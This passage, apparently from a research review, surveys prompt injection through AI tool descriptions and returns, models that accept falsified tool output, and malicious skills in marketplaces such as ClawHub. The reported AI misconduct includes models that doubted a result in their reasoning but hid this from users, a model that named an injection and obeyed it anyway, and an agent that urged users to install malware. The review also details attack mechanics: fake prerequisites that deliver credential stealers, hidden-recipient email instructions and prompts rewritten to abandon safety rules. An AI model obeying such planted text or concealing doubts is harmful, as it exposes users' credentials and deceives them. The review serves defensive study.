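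The plugin figures combine 50 cases of poisoned descriptions, 24 of hostile returns and 24 of shadowing. In agent-trained models, hostile text succeeded 53.3% of the time in descriptions and 6.7% in returns. Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat metadata as instructions and returns as data. But they matched wording only between the user's message and the plugin, not between descriptions and returns, so the text in the descriptions could have succeeded more often because it was more persuasive.

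The counts they publish make it possible to check this by comparing each kind of attack with its own version in the user's message.

| Kind of attack | Agent-trained: user's message | Agent-trained: plugin | General: user's message | General: plugin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned description | 60.4% | 53.3% | 90.1% | 46.1% |
| Hostile return | 26.1% | 6.7% | 43.3% | 16.7% |
| Shadowing | 62.5% | 49.2% | 86.4% | 58.5% |

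The texts written for returns were weaker even in the user's message, perhaps partly because some of them appeared there inside a quoted email and so didn't read as the user's own words. Even so, agent-trained models obeyed poisoned descriptions 88% as often as the same text from the user, but hostile returns only about a quarter as often. For general models, the figures are 51% and 38%. Position therefore seems to matter a good deal in agent-trained models and rather less in general ones, though a firm answer would require testing the same texts in both places.

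MCPTox tested InjecAgent's texts, which were written for tool returns, as tool descriptions, and they failed almost completely. Moving text into a description therefore does not necessarily make it more effective. A return reaches the model in the middle of a task, when a bare command may be enough, whereas a description has to work as a standing rule.

In a control with the tools present but no hostile text, no model made the harmful call. In another, the poisoned description appeared as catalogue text for a tool the model could not call. The attack's success rate fell by about half in agent-trained models, to 25.5%, and fell to 26.3% in general models. A host that shows the model descriptions of uninstalled plugins is therefore still exposed to any hostile text in them.

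Syed and Yasaei also looked inside two of the models. In GPT-OSS 120B, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations distinguished hostile text from harmless text with at least 94% accuracy when they trained and tested it on text in the same place. When they trained it on user messages and tested it on plugin text, or the reverse, it did no better than chance through most of the network. Copying activations from a hostile prompt into a harmless one shifted the output towards what the hostile prompt produced, which shows that the hostile text affected the model internally. But a monitor trained on hostile user messages might still miss the same attack in a plugin's description.

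The absolute rates in this study deserve little weight. The study used a generic set of tools and conspicuous targets, and attacks through its poisoned descriptions succeeded 16% to 73% of the time, depending on the model. Against the same ten models, 379 cases from MCPTox, with realistic tools and names, succeeded only 1.8% to 20.8% of the time. The models ranked similarly on the two sets, with a rank correlation of 0.62, but with only ten models the true figure could lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.87. The attacks were also fixed English texts in a single exchange, whereas a real attacker could adjust the wording after each failure.

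### Results on newer closed models

Syed and Yasaei tested only open-weight models, and most of the models in MCPTox are now old. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attacks, most of them through descriptions, on 18 models in each of the eleven frameworks and through OpenAI's plain interface. They planted a secret file and set up a server to record any data it received. The secret reached the server in 12.1% of the attacks they counted as successes. Most of the successes were weaker, such as a call that contained the attacker's address.

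| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused, citing the poisoned description, in 223 of 530 trials (42%), compared with refusal rates of under 3% in MCPTox a year earlier. However, in four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model labelled the text a prompt injection (an attempt to control it through planted instructions) and then obeyed it anyway. Newer models are not always safer. Mistral Large 3 failed about twice as often as Mistral Large 2.

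Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge serious limits to what the low rates show. Their attacks follow published techniques and were the same for every model, so similar attacks may have been in a model's training data. They also did not measure how well each model completed its task without an attack, so a low rate can also mean that a model is poor at using tools. DeepSeek-R1's rate was only 3.6% in their tests, but it obeyed 70.9% of the attacks in MCPTox.

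*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates for some closed models. One of its attacks uses a plugin's description to make the model alter the arguments of a call. The attack never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, but it succeeded in 66.7% of trials against GPT-5.5 and in all trials against Gemini 3.1. Each figure rests on 15 trials, and in a separate run of five trials GPT-5.5's rate was only 20%. Descriptions worked better on Opus 4.7 when the requested action was less alarming. In 40% of trials, it made an unnecessary call that a description presented as a prerequisite, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each did so in 80%.

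*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the five conditions where the attack depended on how a tool's description was framed, the newer models called the malicious tool less often in three, by 13 to 18 points, and equally often in the other two. These results suggest uneven progress. The best models now resist familiar attacks well, but an operator who serves many hosts can't assume they all run the best models.

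### Does training for tool use teach deference?

One explanation is that developers train models to obey tool descriptions. A model in training succeeds at tasks partly by doing what these descriptions require, such as supplying a date in a certain format or calling one function before another. If the descriptions are nearly always honest, following them nearly always helps, and training does little to teach the model when not to follow them.

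The behavior of agent-trained models fits this account. They obeyed descriptions nearly as often as they obeyed the user, and returns far less often, as one would expect if training had taught them that descriptions explain what to do and returns supply material to work on. They also obeyed poisoned descriptions slightly more often than general models (53.3% against 46.1%). The effect of reasoning in MCPTox is at least compatible with this account, since a model that works through every line of a description has more chances to act on a malicious line.

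These results are correlational, since Syed and Yasaei sorted the models by what developers wrote on model cards, and the two groups differ in much besides tool training. Individual models also fit the pattern poorly. GPT-OSS 120B, which is agent-trained, was the only model that clearly obeyed plugin text more often than the same text from the user. Qwen3 Next 80B, also agent-trained, discounted plugin text more heavily than four of the five general models. The gap between the group scores comes from how the models responded to the user's message, so agent training may have coincided with more resistance to suspicious user requests and no change in how the models treat plugins.

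The recent Claude models fit a strong version of the explanation even less well. Anthropic builds them for agent work too, yet they obeyed the fewest poisoned descriptions in July 2026. So other training can apparently offset much of what tool training teaches, at least for attacks of a known kind. None of these studies tested the explanation directly, which would mean training copies of one model with different amounts of tool use and giving each copy the same poisoned descriptions.

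### Ranking the sources of instruction

Developers can also train a model to follow what researchers call an instruction hierarchy, in which the system message outranks the user and the user outranks anything a tool returns. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher source. Models already show something like this hierarchy. In Syed and Yasaei's experiments, both groups obeyed hostile text more often when it was in the system message than when it was in a plugin.

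*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) measured how reliably models keep to such a ranking. Across 32 model configurations, models followed the system message over a conflicting user message 84.6% of the time on average, and the user's task over instructions in a tool's output 69.6% of the time. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Adding a warning about tool output to the system message helped some models but not others.

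These tests placed the hostile instructions in tool returns. A model can ignore any instructions it finds there and still do its job, because a return is only meant to supply information for the user's task. False facts in a return are a different problem, since the model is supposed to use the facts. A tool's description can't be ranked last in the same way, because the model has to follow some of it to use the tool.

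A ranking of instructions also resolves only conflicts between them. If the user names one recipient for an email and a description names another, the model should follow the user. This kind of attack succeeded most often in MCPTox, so better ranking could prevent a good deal of harm. But if the user asks for a new file and the description adds the step of reading an SSH key first, that step doesn't contradict anything the user said, so the model needs some other reason to refuse it.

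A host could limit each description to its own tool, so that an addition tool's description could not include instructions about email. This would rule out the most obvious cases of shadowing, but also legitimate lines such as "Use read_text_file instead", which Shaikh and Montaruli found among the harmless descriptions they collected. Allowing references to the same publisher's tools would permit most of these lines, but only if the host knows which tools share a publisher. The rule also would not have stopped Invariant Labs' first attack, because the description of `add` only explained what to put in that tool's own argument.

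Another option is to hide the publisher's description from the model. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes a proposal called TRUSTDESC, which generates each description from the tool's code and treats the publisher's version as untrusted. The model still gets the guidance it needs, but not directly from the publisher. This approach requires access to the code, which a marketplace doesn't have when a server runs on the publisher's own machines.

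## Why a model believes what a plugin returns

A plugin can do harm without giving the model any instructions. Suppose the analyst's data plugin returns last year's air-quality figures under this year's date. The model stores them in her database and reports that the job is done. A monitor looking for forbidden actions would find none, because she wanted every call the model made.

Models need different defences against obeying instructions in a plugin's output and against believing false statements in it. A false figure could still mislead the agent-trained models that rarely obeyed such instructions.

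### How often models accept false returns

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools. They changed only the part of each correct return that affected the answer.

The first tool was a web search, used to answer 418 factual questions. A language model rewrote the results to support a wrong but plausible answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. The second was a sub-agent, a separate model that takes on part of the work. It returned short summaries of papers and novels, each with one main claim replaced by a false one. The third ran Python code for 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in its output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half the problems.

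The adoption rate is how often false content returned by a tool appeared in the model's final answer. A high rate doesn't prove that the model was at fault, since it may have had no better information. The override rate therefore counts only items that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
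| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Models differed widely around these averages. Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted 8.3% of the false arithmetic results and GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.4%. The four GPT models solved 85 to 94% of the arithmetic problems unaided, but abandoned about half or more of those correct answers when the tool returned a false result. No model consistently resisted false results across all three tools.

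Outdated knowledge doesn't explain the search results, because the override rate was still 54% on questions whose answers never change. All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey that never reached orbit.

Models caught obvious errors more often than subtle ones. They adopted 56% of the false arithmetic results that kept the right sign but only 15% of those with the sign reversed. When the search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, adoption fell to 12.6%. A hostile publisher would therefore choose plausible errors.

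Yang and colleagues also ran the search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, using 90 of the questions. Adoption ranged from 49 to 59%. The override rate, here based on a single unaided attempt, ranged from 33 to 40%. The sample is small (the 95% interval for Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 14 to 55%), but the results show no sign that stronger models avoid the problem.

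The search test was harsh in that every relevant result gave the same false answer and kept the original site's domain in its address. A person who saw several apparently independent sites agree might well have believed them too. Ordinary errors on the web are rarely so uniform, but a hostile search plugin could produce such results because it controls everything it returns.

Errors also build up across tools. In another test, six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. They were right about 98% of the time when the tools returned correct results, but only 20 to 26% of the time when both tools returned false ones.

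### Doubts that users never see

Some models detected that a result was wrong but used it anyway. Yang and colleagues examined the final reasoning of two Qwen3 models in runs where the models adopted a false arithmetic result. The smaller model's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of these runs and the correct value in 73%, compared with 96% and 64% for the larger model. The smaller model never warned the user, and the larger one did so in 7% of these runs. Mentions of the correct value are stronger evidence that the models detected the error, because some of the conflicts concerned only rounding or formatting.

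Reasoning summaries from two GPT models mentioned conflicts much less often, in 4 to 15% of cases. OpenAI releases only summaries, though, so the full reasoning may have included doubts that the summaries left out.

In the search and arithmetic tests, 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content included a warning. Most of the warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer, and without it the rate was 1.5%. A user who gets no warning has nothing to report to the marketplace, and asking models to rate plugins would run into the same problem.

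In three open-weight models, a simple classifier could also distinguish true results from false ones almost perfectly using the models' internal activations, even though the models had accepted both. Yang and colleagues then tried to use this difference by shifting the activations as the model wrote. At a low setting, Qwen3-30B accepted fewer false results and kept its accuracy on true ones. At the highest setting, its accuracy with a tool that returned true results fell from 100% to 10%.

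### Models that ignore a correct tool

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, found that open models trained to combine mathematical reasoning with Python code can make the opposite error and ignore correct tool results. They used a language model to audit more than 32,000 solutions. In 40 to 60% of the wrong solutions, the model's reasoning contradicted the code's output, and in over half of the contradictions the model kept to its own reasoning. For every model and test they examined in detail, the model ignored a correct tool result in at least 15% of the errors.

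The two studies conflict less than they appear to. When a tool returns correct output, a model that believes it will usually be right, so a sample of wrong answers over-represents cases where the model didn't believe the tool. The mathematical models also reasoned at length around each piece of code, so they often had their own answer. In the arithmetic test, by contrast, Yang and colleagues instructed the model to "Use the tool to solve the problem", which encourages it to defer to the tool.

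Xu and colleagues improved accuracy by measuring how confident the model was in the code it had written. Their score is

$$C = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \max p(c_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the code and $\max p(c_i)$ is the highest probability the model gave to any token at position $i$. If $C$ is at least 0.96, the software inserts a sentence telling the model to believe the result. Otherwise it inserts one telling the model to reconsider. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points across eight models.

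This helps when the executor is honest, because its output then depends on the quality of the code it receives, but it would be dangerous if the executor were hostile. The score measures the quality of the request, not the honesty of the reply, so a model that wrote good code would be told to believe the result even if the executor had falsified it.

### Does a tool's return carry special authority?

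*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) reports three studies in which Claude Opus 5 had to give the colour code assigned to an item or abstain. In the first study, the model gave a false code in 14 of 24 trials when the code appeared in a tool's record, but in none of 22 when it appeared in an earlier statement by the assistant. A repeat four days later produced false codes in 7 of 24 and 0 of 24 trials, respectively.

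In the third study, Bronder removed the difference by putting two records, one returned by a tool and one written as ordinary text, in the user's final message and telling the model to inspect both. The model gave the false code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool's record and in 60 of 60 when it was in the text. A false claim therefore didn't need to come from a tool for the model to accept it. The model had no evidence that the code was false, so it may simply have been doing the task it was given.

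In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the effect of the source of false information depended on the task. Six models adopted false search results about equally often whether they came from a tool (75%) or from the user (77%). With arithmetic, adoption fell from 40% when a tool supplied the wrong number to 2% when the user did. The model's access to the tool also changed, so the model may just have done the sum itself.

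Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, found a case where a model deferred less to a tool than to quoted text. Four Claude models answered yes-or-no questions about medical images and then received a false finding, either from an image-analysis tool or in a quotation attributed to a radiologist. Claude Opus 5 abandoned a correct answer in 1 of 13 cases after the tool's finding and in 10 of 13 after the quotation. The study was a small pilot that changed the named source and the form of delivery together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

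Opus 5 resisted the tool mostly by ignoring it. In 16 of 18 cases, it gave the same answer whether the tool's finding was true or false. Ignoring a plugin protects the model from a hostile one, but the model also loses the benefit of accurate findings.

### When deference is reasonable

Developers give models tools to supply abilities the models lack. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), twelve models solved 17 to 42% of a set of long puzzles by reasoning alone, and 76 to 94% when they could pass the puzzle to an exact solver. A model that did not accept the solver's answers would lose most of that benefit.

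A simple calculation shows how strong the case for deference can be. Suppose a tool is right with probability $t$, the model is right with probability $m$, and their errors are independent. If they disagree and one of them is right, the odds in favour of the tool are

$$\frac{t(1-m)}{m(1-t)}$$

If a tool is right 99% of the time and a model is right 90% of the time, the odds are 11 to 1 that the tool is right when they disagree. The model should therefore defer to the tool, even on problems the model usually solves. Some of the overrides that Yang and colleagues counted may reflect this sensible policy, applied in the unusual case where the tool had been corrupted.

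A hostile plugin defeats this policy because its errors aren't random. It can return correct data for months and then falsify the one figure its publisher cares about. Its overall accuracy would stay high, but would be little evidence that this figure was correct.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much relying on a tool helps or harms a model's answers. Models answered questions that required several searches, and each answer was scored from 0 to 100 by how closely its words matched the correct one. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with honest results, 22.3 with no evidence and 4.7 with misleading results. GPT-4o scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8. Qwen's score recovered to 39.1 when honest results followed an early misleading one, but a hostile plugin doesn't have to return any honest results.

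Models, then, are poor at judging when to defer, though they do better in some settings. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) studied models under pressure from a user who disagreed with them about a puzzle. They gave in 35.5% of the time on puzzles they couldn't solve, but only 3.5% of the time on those they solved reliably. Knowing the answer helped much less in Yang and colleagues' search test, where models still gave up more than half of their correct answers.

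Models can also rely on a tool too little. In *Nudgeability* (2026), models with free access to a tool guaranteed to be correct still answered without it on 19 to 96% of problems, depending mainly on the task.

It is unclear whether more capable models will be better at telling true returns from false ones. In Yang and colleagues' tests, larger models generally adopted fewer false returns, though not with every tool. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) reports the reverse for agents that used a graph neural network, a model that makes predictions from the links between items. Stronger agents copied the network's output more completely, even when they could have done better without it.

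### Asking the model to check

Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models. The instructions were to compare each result a plugin returned with what the model already knew ("Compare"), to make a different kind of check if the two conflicted ("Verify"), and to report unresolved conflicts to the user ("Disclose"). The table gives the models' accuracy when the results were correct and how often they adopted false ones.

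| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Web search, adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor, accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code executor, adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

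Comparing reduced adoption most for search and summaries but lowered accuracy by three to four points when the tools returned true results. Nearly all of the loss in search came from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. In the runs with false results, the share in which this model received the planted answer fell from about 90% to 49%, which suggests that it searched less, perhaps because it had been told to doubt its tools.

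Verifying barely reduced accuracy, so Yang and colleagues recommend it as a starting point. But models still adopted 70% of the false search results, perhaps partly because the second search went to the same corrupted tool. A hostile plugin could likewise answer the follow-up question falsely.

Checking against an independent source is more promising. In a separate run, Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a second tool that always returned the correct code. The model used it in all 144 trials and never answered with a false code in the 96 trials that contained one. Other parts of the set-up also changed in that run, and few real tasks come with a checker that is free and always right.

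More reasoning can replace a second source when the model can work out the answer itself. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Claude Sonnet 5's success on the harder puzzles rose from 69.9% to 100% with maximum reasoning. But a model can't work out this morning's air quality by reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that rejecting bad evidence helps only if the model has a reliable answer to use instead.

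Further training has so far done little better than prompting. In their most consistent method, Yang and colleagues trained models on pairs of responses to prefer the one that resisted a false return. This lowered adoption of false returns by at most 4.7 points, and in that case accuracy with honest returns fell by 1.7 points.

### Labelling returns by reliability

A plugin's result can also carry a reliability label. Yang and colleagues attached such labels to false search results and told six models to consider the labels. Average adoption of the false results was 70.3% with a "Low" label, 74.9% with "High" and 75.4% with no label. Without that instruction, the labels had no statistically significant effect.

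Only false results carried labels in that test, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a model would lose if a true result were labeled "Low". Bronder's first study suggests that the loss could be large. One version of the tool's record included a field marked "unchecked" and two notes of caution. The model gave the false code about as often as it did with the original version (15 of 24 trials, compared with 14), but when the record was true, its correct answers fell from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12. The sample was small and the new version changed ten fields at once, so the label may not have been the cause.

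If publishers wrote their own labels, a hostile publisher would choose "High". This would have gained it almost nothing in Yang and colleagues' test, because models treated "High" much like no label. A label from the host or marketplace would be harder to fake, but models still adopted seven in ten false results when the label was an accurate "Low".

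## Malicious plugins found in real marketplaces

Researchers staged nearly all the attacks described so far. Real attackers began using a plugin marketplace on a large scale in January 2026, and most used a trick that works at least as well on people as on models.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

OpenClaw, previously known as Clawdbot and Moltbot, is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers, where it can read files and run commands. Its users get skills from ClawHub, where at the time anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish. On February 1, the security company Koi (2026) reported that it had checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc. Koi sells software that controls what employees install, so it benefits from alarm about marketplaces, but it published the names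 of all 341 skills, which let others check its work.

*ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to January 27. A mass release began on January 31, when seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account, hightower6eu. Most were disguised as tools OpenClaw users were likely to want. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the attackers also inflated download counts and ratings to push their skills above legitimate ones.

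These skills had professional-looking documentation, often 500 to 700 lines long, which Antiy thinks was probably written by an AI. In a section headed "Prerequisites", the attackers claimed that the skill needed a helper program, such as `openclaw-agent`. Windows users were told to download an archive from GitHub and open it with a supplied password, which kept automated scanners from inspecting the contents. Mac users were told to copy a command from a text-sharing site and paste it into the Terminal. The command displayed an official-looking web address, but its working part was an encoded string that fetched a script from the attackers' server. The script then downloaded a program.

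On a Mac, that program was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It showed a fake dialog asking for the user's system password, then sent the attackers the user's browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys.

The skills themselves often contained no malware. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), a report by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, describes a skill called "Yahoo Finance" whose workflow was malicious but which no antivirus engine flagged, because the package held almost no code.

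The main target was the user. Antiy notes that OpenClaw users were accustomed to complicated installations, so one more helper program would not have seemed strange. But the agent reads the same instructions and can install the program itself. When the security vendor Trend Micro tried a similar skill, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the trick and stopped. GPT-4o either installed the program silently or kept prompting the user to install it. When it prompted the user, it was treating the false prerequisite as real and helping to deceive them.

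Koi also found six malicious skills outside the main campaign. Three used another fake helper program. Two offered a working search of the betting site Polymarket, but a line deep in the code gave the attacker remote control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. The last posed as a weather tool and sent out the file where OpenClaw keeps its keys. The Polymarket and weather skills deceived both the user and the model, since the model ran each tool for its advertised purpose and nothing in the documentation looked suspicious.

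### Why the ClawHub counts differ

On February 3, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at Snyk, a company that sells security scanning, examined an archive of the skills ClawHub had ever hosted. In *Technical Report* (2026), they confirmed that 76 of its 3,984 skills were malicious. Their count is far below Koi's 341 because it includes only skills they had checked by hand, and they did not have time to check everything their scanner flagged. The scanner had raised critical-level alarms on 534 skills.

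Two days later, Antiy reported 1,184 malicious packages across ClawHub's entire history, including skills the marketplace had already removed. Antiy's total may include several versions of the same skill, whereas Snyk's researchers counted each skill once. Two accounts had published 1,067 of the 1,184 packages.

By February 16, Koi's own count of malicious skills had more than doubled to 824. ClawHub had grown faster, to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from 11.9% to under 8%.

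Some later papers repeat these numbers without their dates. *SkillGate* (2026) reports 1,184 malicious packages, or roughly 20% of listed skills, while *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites the company Cisco for more than 800, also roughly 20%. Those figures imply marketplaces of about 5,900 and 4,000 skills. ClawHub passed through both sizes within a few weeks, but if Cisco's number is Koi's 824, the correct share is under 8%. Dividing a count of everything ever published by the number of skills listed on one day also doesn't give a valid share.

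These figures don't measure the number of victims. Antiy found 60 malicious skills from one account still online, with a total of 14,285 downloads, but a download doesn't show that anyone ran the malware, and attackers can inflate download counts.

### A snapshot of 98,380 skills

The best evidence on what malicious skills do comes from two other marketplaces, shortly before ClawHavoc. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which index skills stored on GitHub. They searched the code and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, using a language model to help read the instructions, and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it read and where it sent data. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers independently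 reviewed those 762 and confirmed that 157 were malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills collected.

The true rate is higher, though it is hard to say by how much. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds, so the test would have missed an attack that waited longer. The researchers reviewed a tenth of the candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed. Extrapolating to all unconfirmed candidates would add about 80 malicious skills and bring the rate to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained "dormant triggers", which had not activated during the test. If all of those were malicious, the rate would exceed 4%, but a dormant trigger doesn't prove malicious intent.

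One actor was responsible for 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%). Each imitated a different company's brand, and all 85 shared 26 identical lines. The text stated that the user's credentials were never transmitted, but installation fetched and ran a script from an outside server.

Liu and colleagues divide most of the malicious skills into two types. "Data thieves" (110 skills) download and run outside code, usually to steal passwords or keys. "Agent hijackers" (16 skills) use written instructions to override the agent's normal behaviour. Eight skills did both. One hijacker, an email skill, instructed the agent to add the attacker's address as a hidden recipient and not to mention it in conversation. The instructions included "do NOT ask user permission". Invariant Labs had demonstrated a similar attack with its poisoned addition tool. The skill deceives the user, but the model only has to obey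 it, not believe anything false.

The two techniques appeared together much less often than chance would predict, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of two distinct strategies. But their test treats the 157 skills as independent, and more than half came from one actor's template. At least 83 of that actor's 85 skills ran outside code, and only eight skills in the whole set combined the techniques, so at least 75 of the 110 data thieves must have come from that actor. Without them, the ratio of data thieves to hijackers falls from about seven to one to at most two and a half to one. The proportions therefore mostly reflect how many skills one publisher produced. The types are still useful, since a tool that detects stolen passwords won't detect a sentence about hidden recipients.

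### From 0.16% to 26.1%

A month earlier, a study with the same lead author had reported a much more alarming figure for the same two marketplaces. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 31,132 skills and classed 26.1% as vulnerable. Their definition of vulnerable covers malicious code, careless code, and patterns that could be dangerous whatever the author intended, and their scanner can't reliably tell these apart. A skill could qualify by not specifying an exact version of a component it depends on.

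The same study reports that 5.2% of skills had high-severity patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent", more than 30 times the rate Liu and colleagues later confirmed. Concealed code and access to stored credentials are suspicious, but legitimate tools sometimes need them. The scanner flagged 67.4% of the skills meant for security testing, many of them presumably for functions that such testing requires.

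The published rates can be set side by side.

| Share of skills | What the researchers counted | Marketplace and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | Malicious behaviour seen in a test and confirmed by two reviewers | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | Liu and colleagues |
| 1.9% | Malicious skills confirmed by hand | ClawHub archive, February 3, 2026 | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues |
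| 5.2% | High-severity patterns | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, December 2025 | *Agent Skills in the Wild* |
| Under 8% | Skills judged malicious | ClawHub, February 16, 2026 | Koi |
| 11.9% | Skills judged malicious | ClawHub, February 1, 2026 | Koi |
| 13.4% | Critical-level scanner alarms | ClawHub archive, February 3, 2026 | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues |
| 26.1% | Any vulnerability | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, December 2025 | *Agent Skills in the Wild* |

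The largest differences between the rates come from what is counted. In Snyk's archive, the rate is 1.9% if one counts only confirmed cases and 13.4% if one counts alarms. A marketplace operator can use the higher figures to estimate how many skills a scanner would send to reviewers, but not how many of those skills are hostile.

Measured rates also depend on the date and marketplace. Koi's first audit took place during a campaign, on a young marketplace that a few accounts could fill in a weekend. The same number of malicious skills would have been about a third of one percent of the 98,380 in the larger snapshot. *Agent Skills in the Wild* had to leave out 17.3% of the skills it first collected because their repositories had disappeared, and malicious skills are probably over-represented among those. It also removed exact duplicates, which Snyk's researchers kept whenever the copy had a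 new name or author.

Which listings a study examines can also change its result. Snyk's scanner raised no critical alarm on any of the 100 most used skills on another marketplace, skills.sh. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of 6,309 listings on skillsmp and ClawHub, deliberately left out both the most popular skills and the unused ones. It also notes that the average publisher in its sample had 4.1 listings on skillsmp and 1.7 on ClawHub, so a rate per skill gives prolific publishers more weight on skillsmp than on ClawHub.

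### Ordinary malware, presented as part of the task

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) assembled the largest of these collections of confirmed cases in *MalSkillBench*, with 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. They started from public incident reports, gathered other skills by the same accounts, and recovered deleted ones from version histories. Two researchers reviewed every skill. Of the 703 skills, 86.3% contained a false prerequisite, and two accounts had published 81%.

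Guo and colleagues conclude that most of this is familiar software supply-chain abuse, in which attackers plant malware in components that other people install. For example, a skill called math-calculator contained code that gave an attacker a command line on the victim's computer. Apart from the attacker's address, the code matched that in a malicious package from PyPI, the public index of Python software. A malicious package usually runs when someone installs or imports it, whereas a malicious skill acts while an agent is working on a request, so reading a password can look like setting up a login, and running an unknown program can look like starting a helper.

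The finding comes from a skewed sample. The collection grew from reports, many of them written by security companies, which tend to find what their products look for. Adding more skills from the accounts already named also gives large campaigns extra weight. Still, the snapshot by Liu and colleagues came from other marketplaces and didn't start from incident reports, and most malicious skills in it also ran outside code to steal credentials. In May 2026, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells Koi's product, found two more skills on ClawHub with a false prerequisite, even though the marketplace had added automated scanning by then.

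The phrase "part of the task" fits some of these cases better than others. Many ClawHavoc skills included instructions for Mac users to paste a command into the Terminal, which were addressed to a human. Guo and colleagues describe the same kind of instruction as a trick played on the agent, and Trend Micro's test shows that it can trick an agent, depending on the model.

This ambiguity also explains why Snyk's researchers detected prompt injection in 91% of their confirmed cases, while Guo and colleagues put only 12 of their 703 skills (1.7%) in the categories that attack the agent itself. Snyk counts any hidden or deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose as prompt injection, which could include a false prerequisite. Guo and colleagues classed skills with false prerequisites by what they delivered, which was malware. Neither percentage measures how often a model was deceived.

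### Attacks on the agent itself

The 12 exceptions are the skills in the ClawHub collection that most resemble the attacks researchers have built. The skill project-init changed the agent's settings so that every later session would fetch and run the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. Two others, moltbookagent and publish-dist, tried to rewrite the agent's purpose. A script in one of them replaced the purpose stated in the agent's prompt with serving a named individual and spreading a "Project Exodus" to other agents. Snyk's researchers had also listed both skills as malicious, though they noted that neither took malicious action as such. The skills tried to persuade the agent to abandon its safety rules and inserted odd characters into its messages.

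A few prolific publishers of ordinary malware make such attacks look rarer than they are. Without the two largest accounts, 134 of the 703 skills remain, and the 12 make up at most 9% of them. In the snapshot by Liu and colleagues, at least 14 of the 72 skills outside the brand-imitation template, about a fifth, were agent hijackers.

Unit 42 found two subtler schemes on ClawHub between February and May 2026. A skill called money-radar offered advice on banks and brokerages. It had the agent download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's site before answering any financial question. The list came with an instruction to always use the referral links provided, so the agent presented paid referrals as advice. This deceived both the model and the user without stealing any passwords. The other skill, letssendit, had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet before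 the launch of a new token. The operator could then buy the token first, at the lowest price. Outside buyers might have mistaken the agents' coordinated activity for real demand.

### Laboratory attacks not yet seen in use

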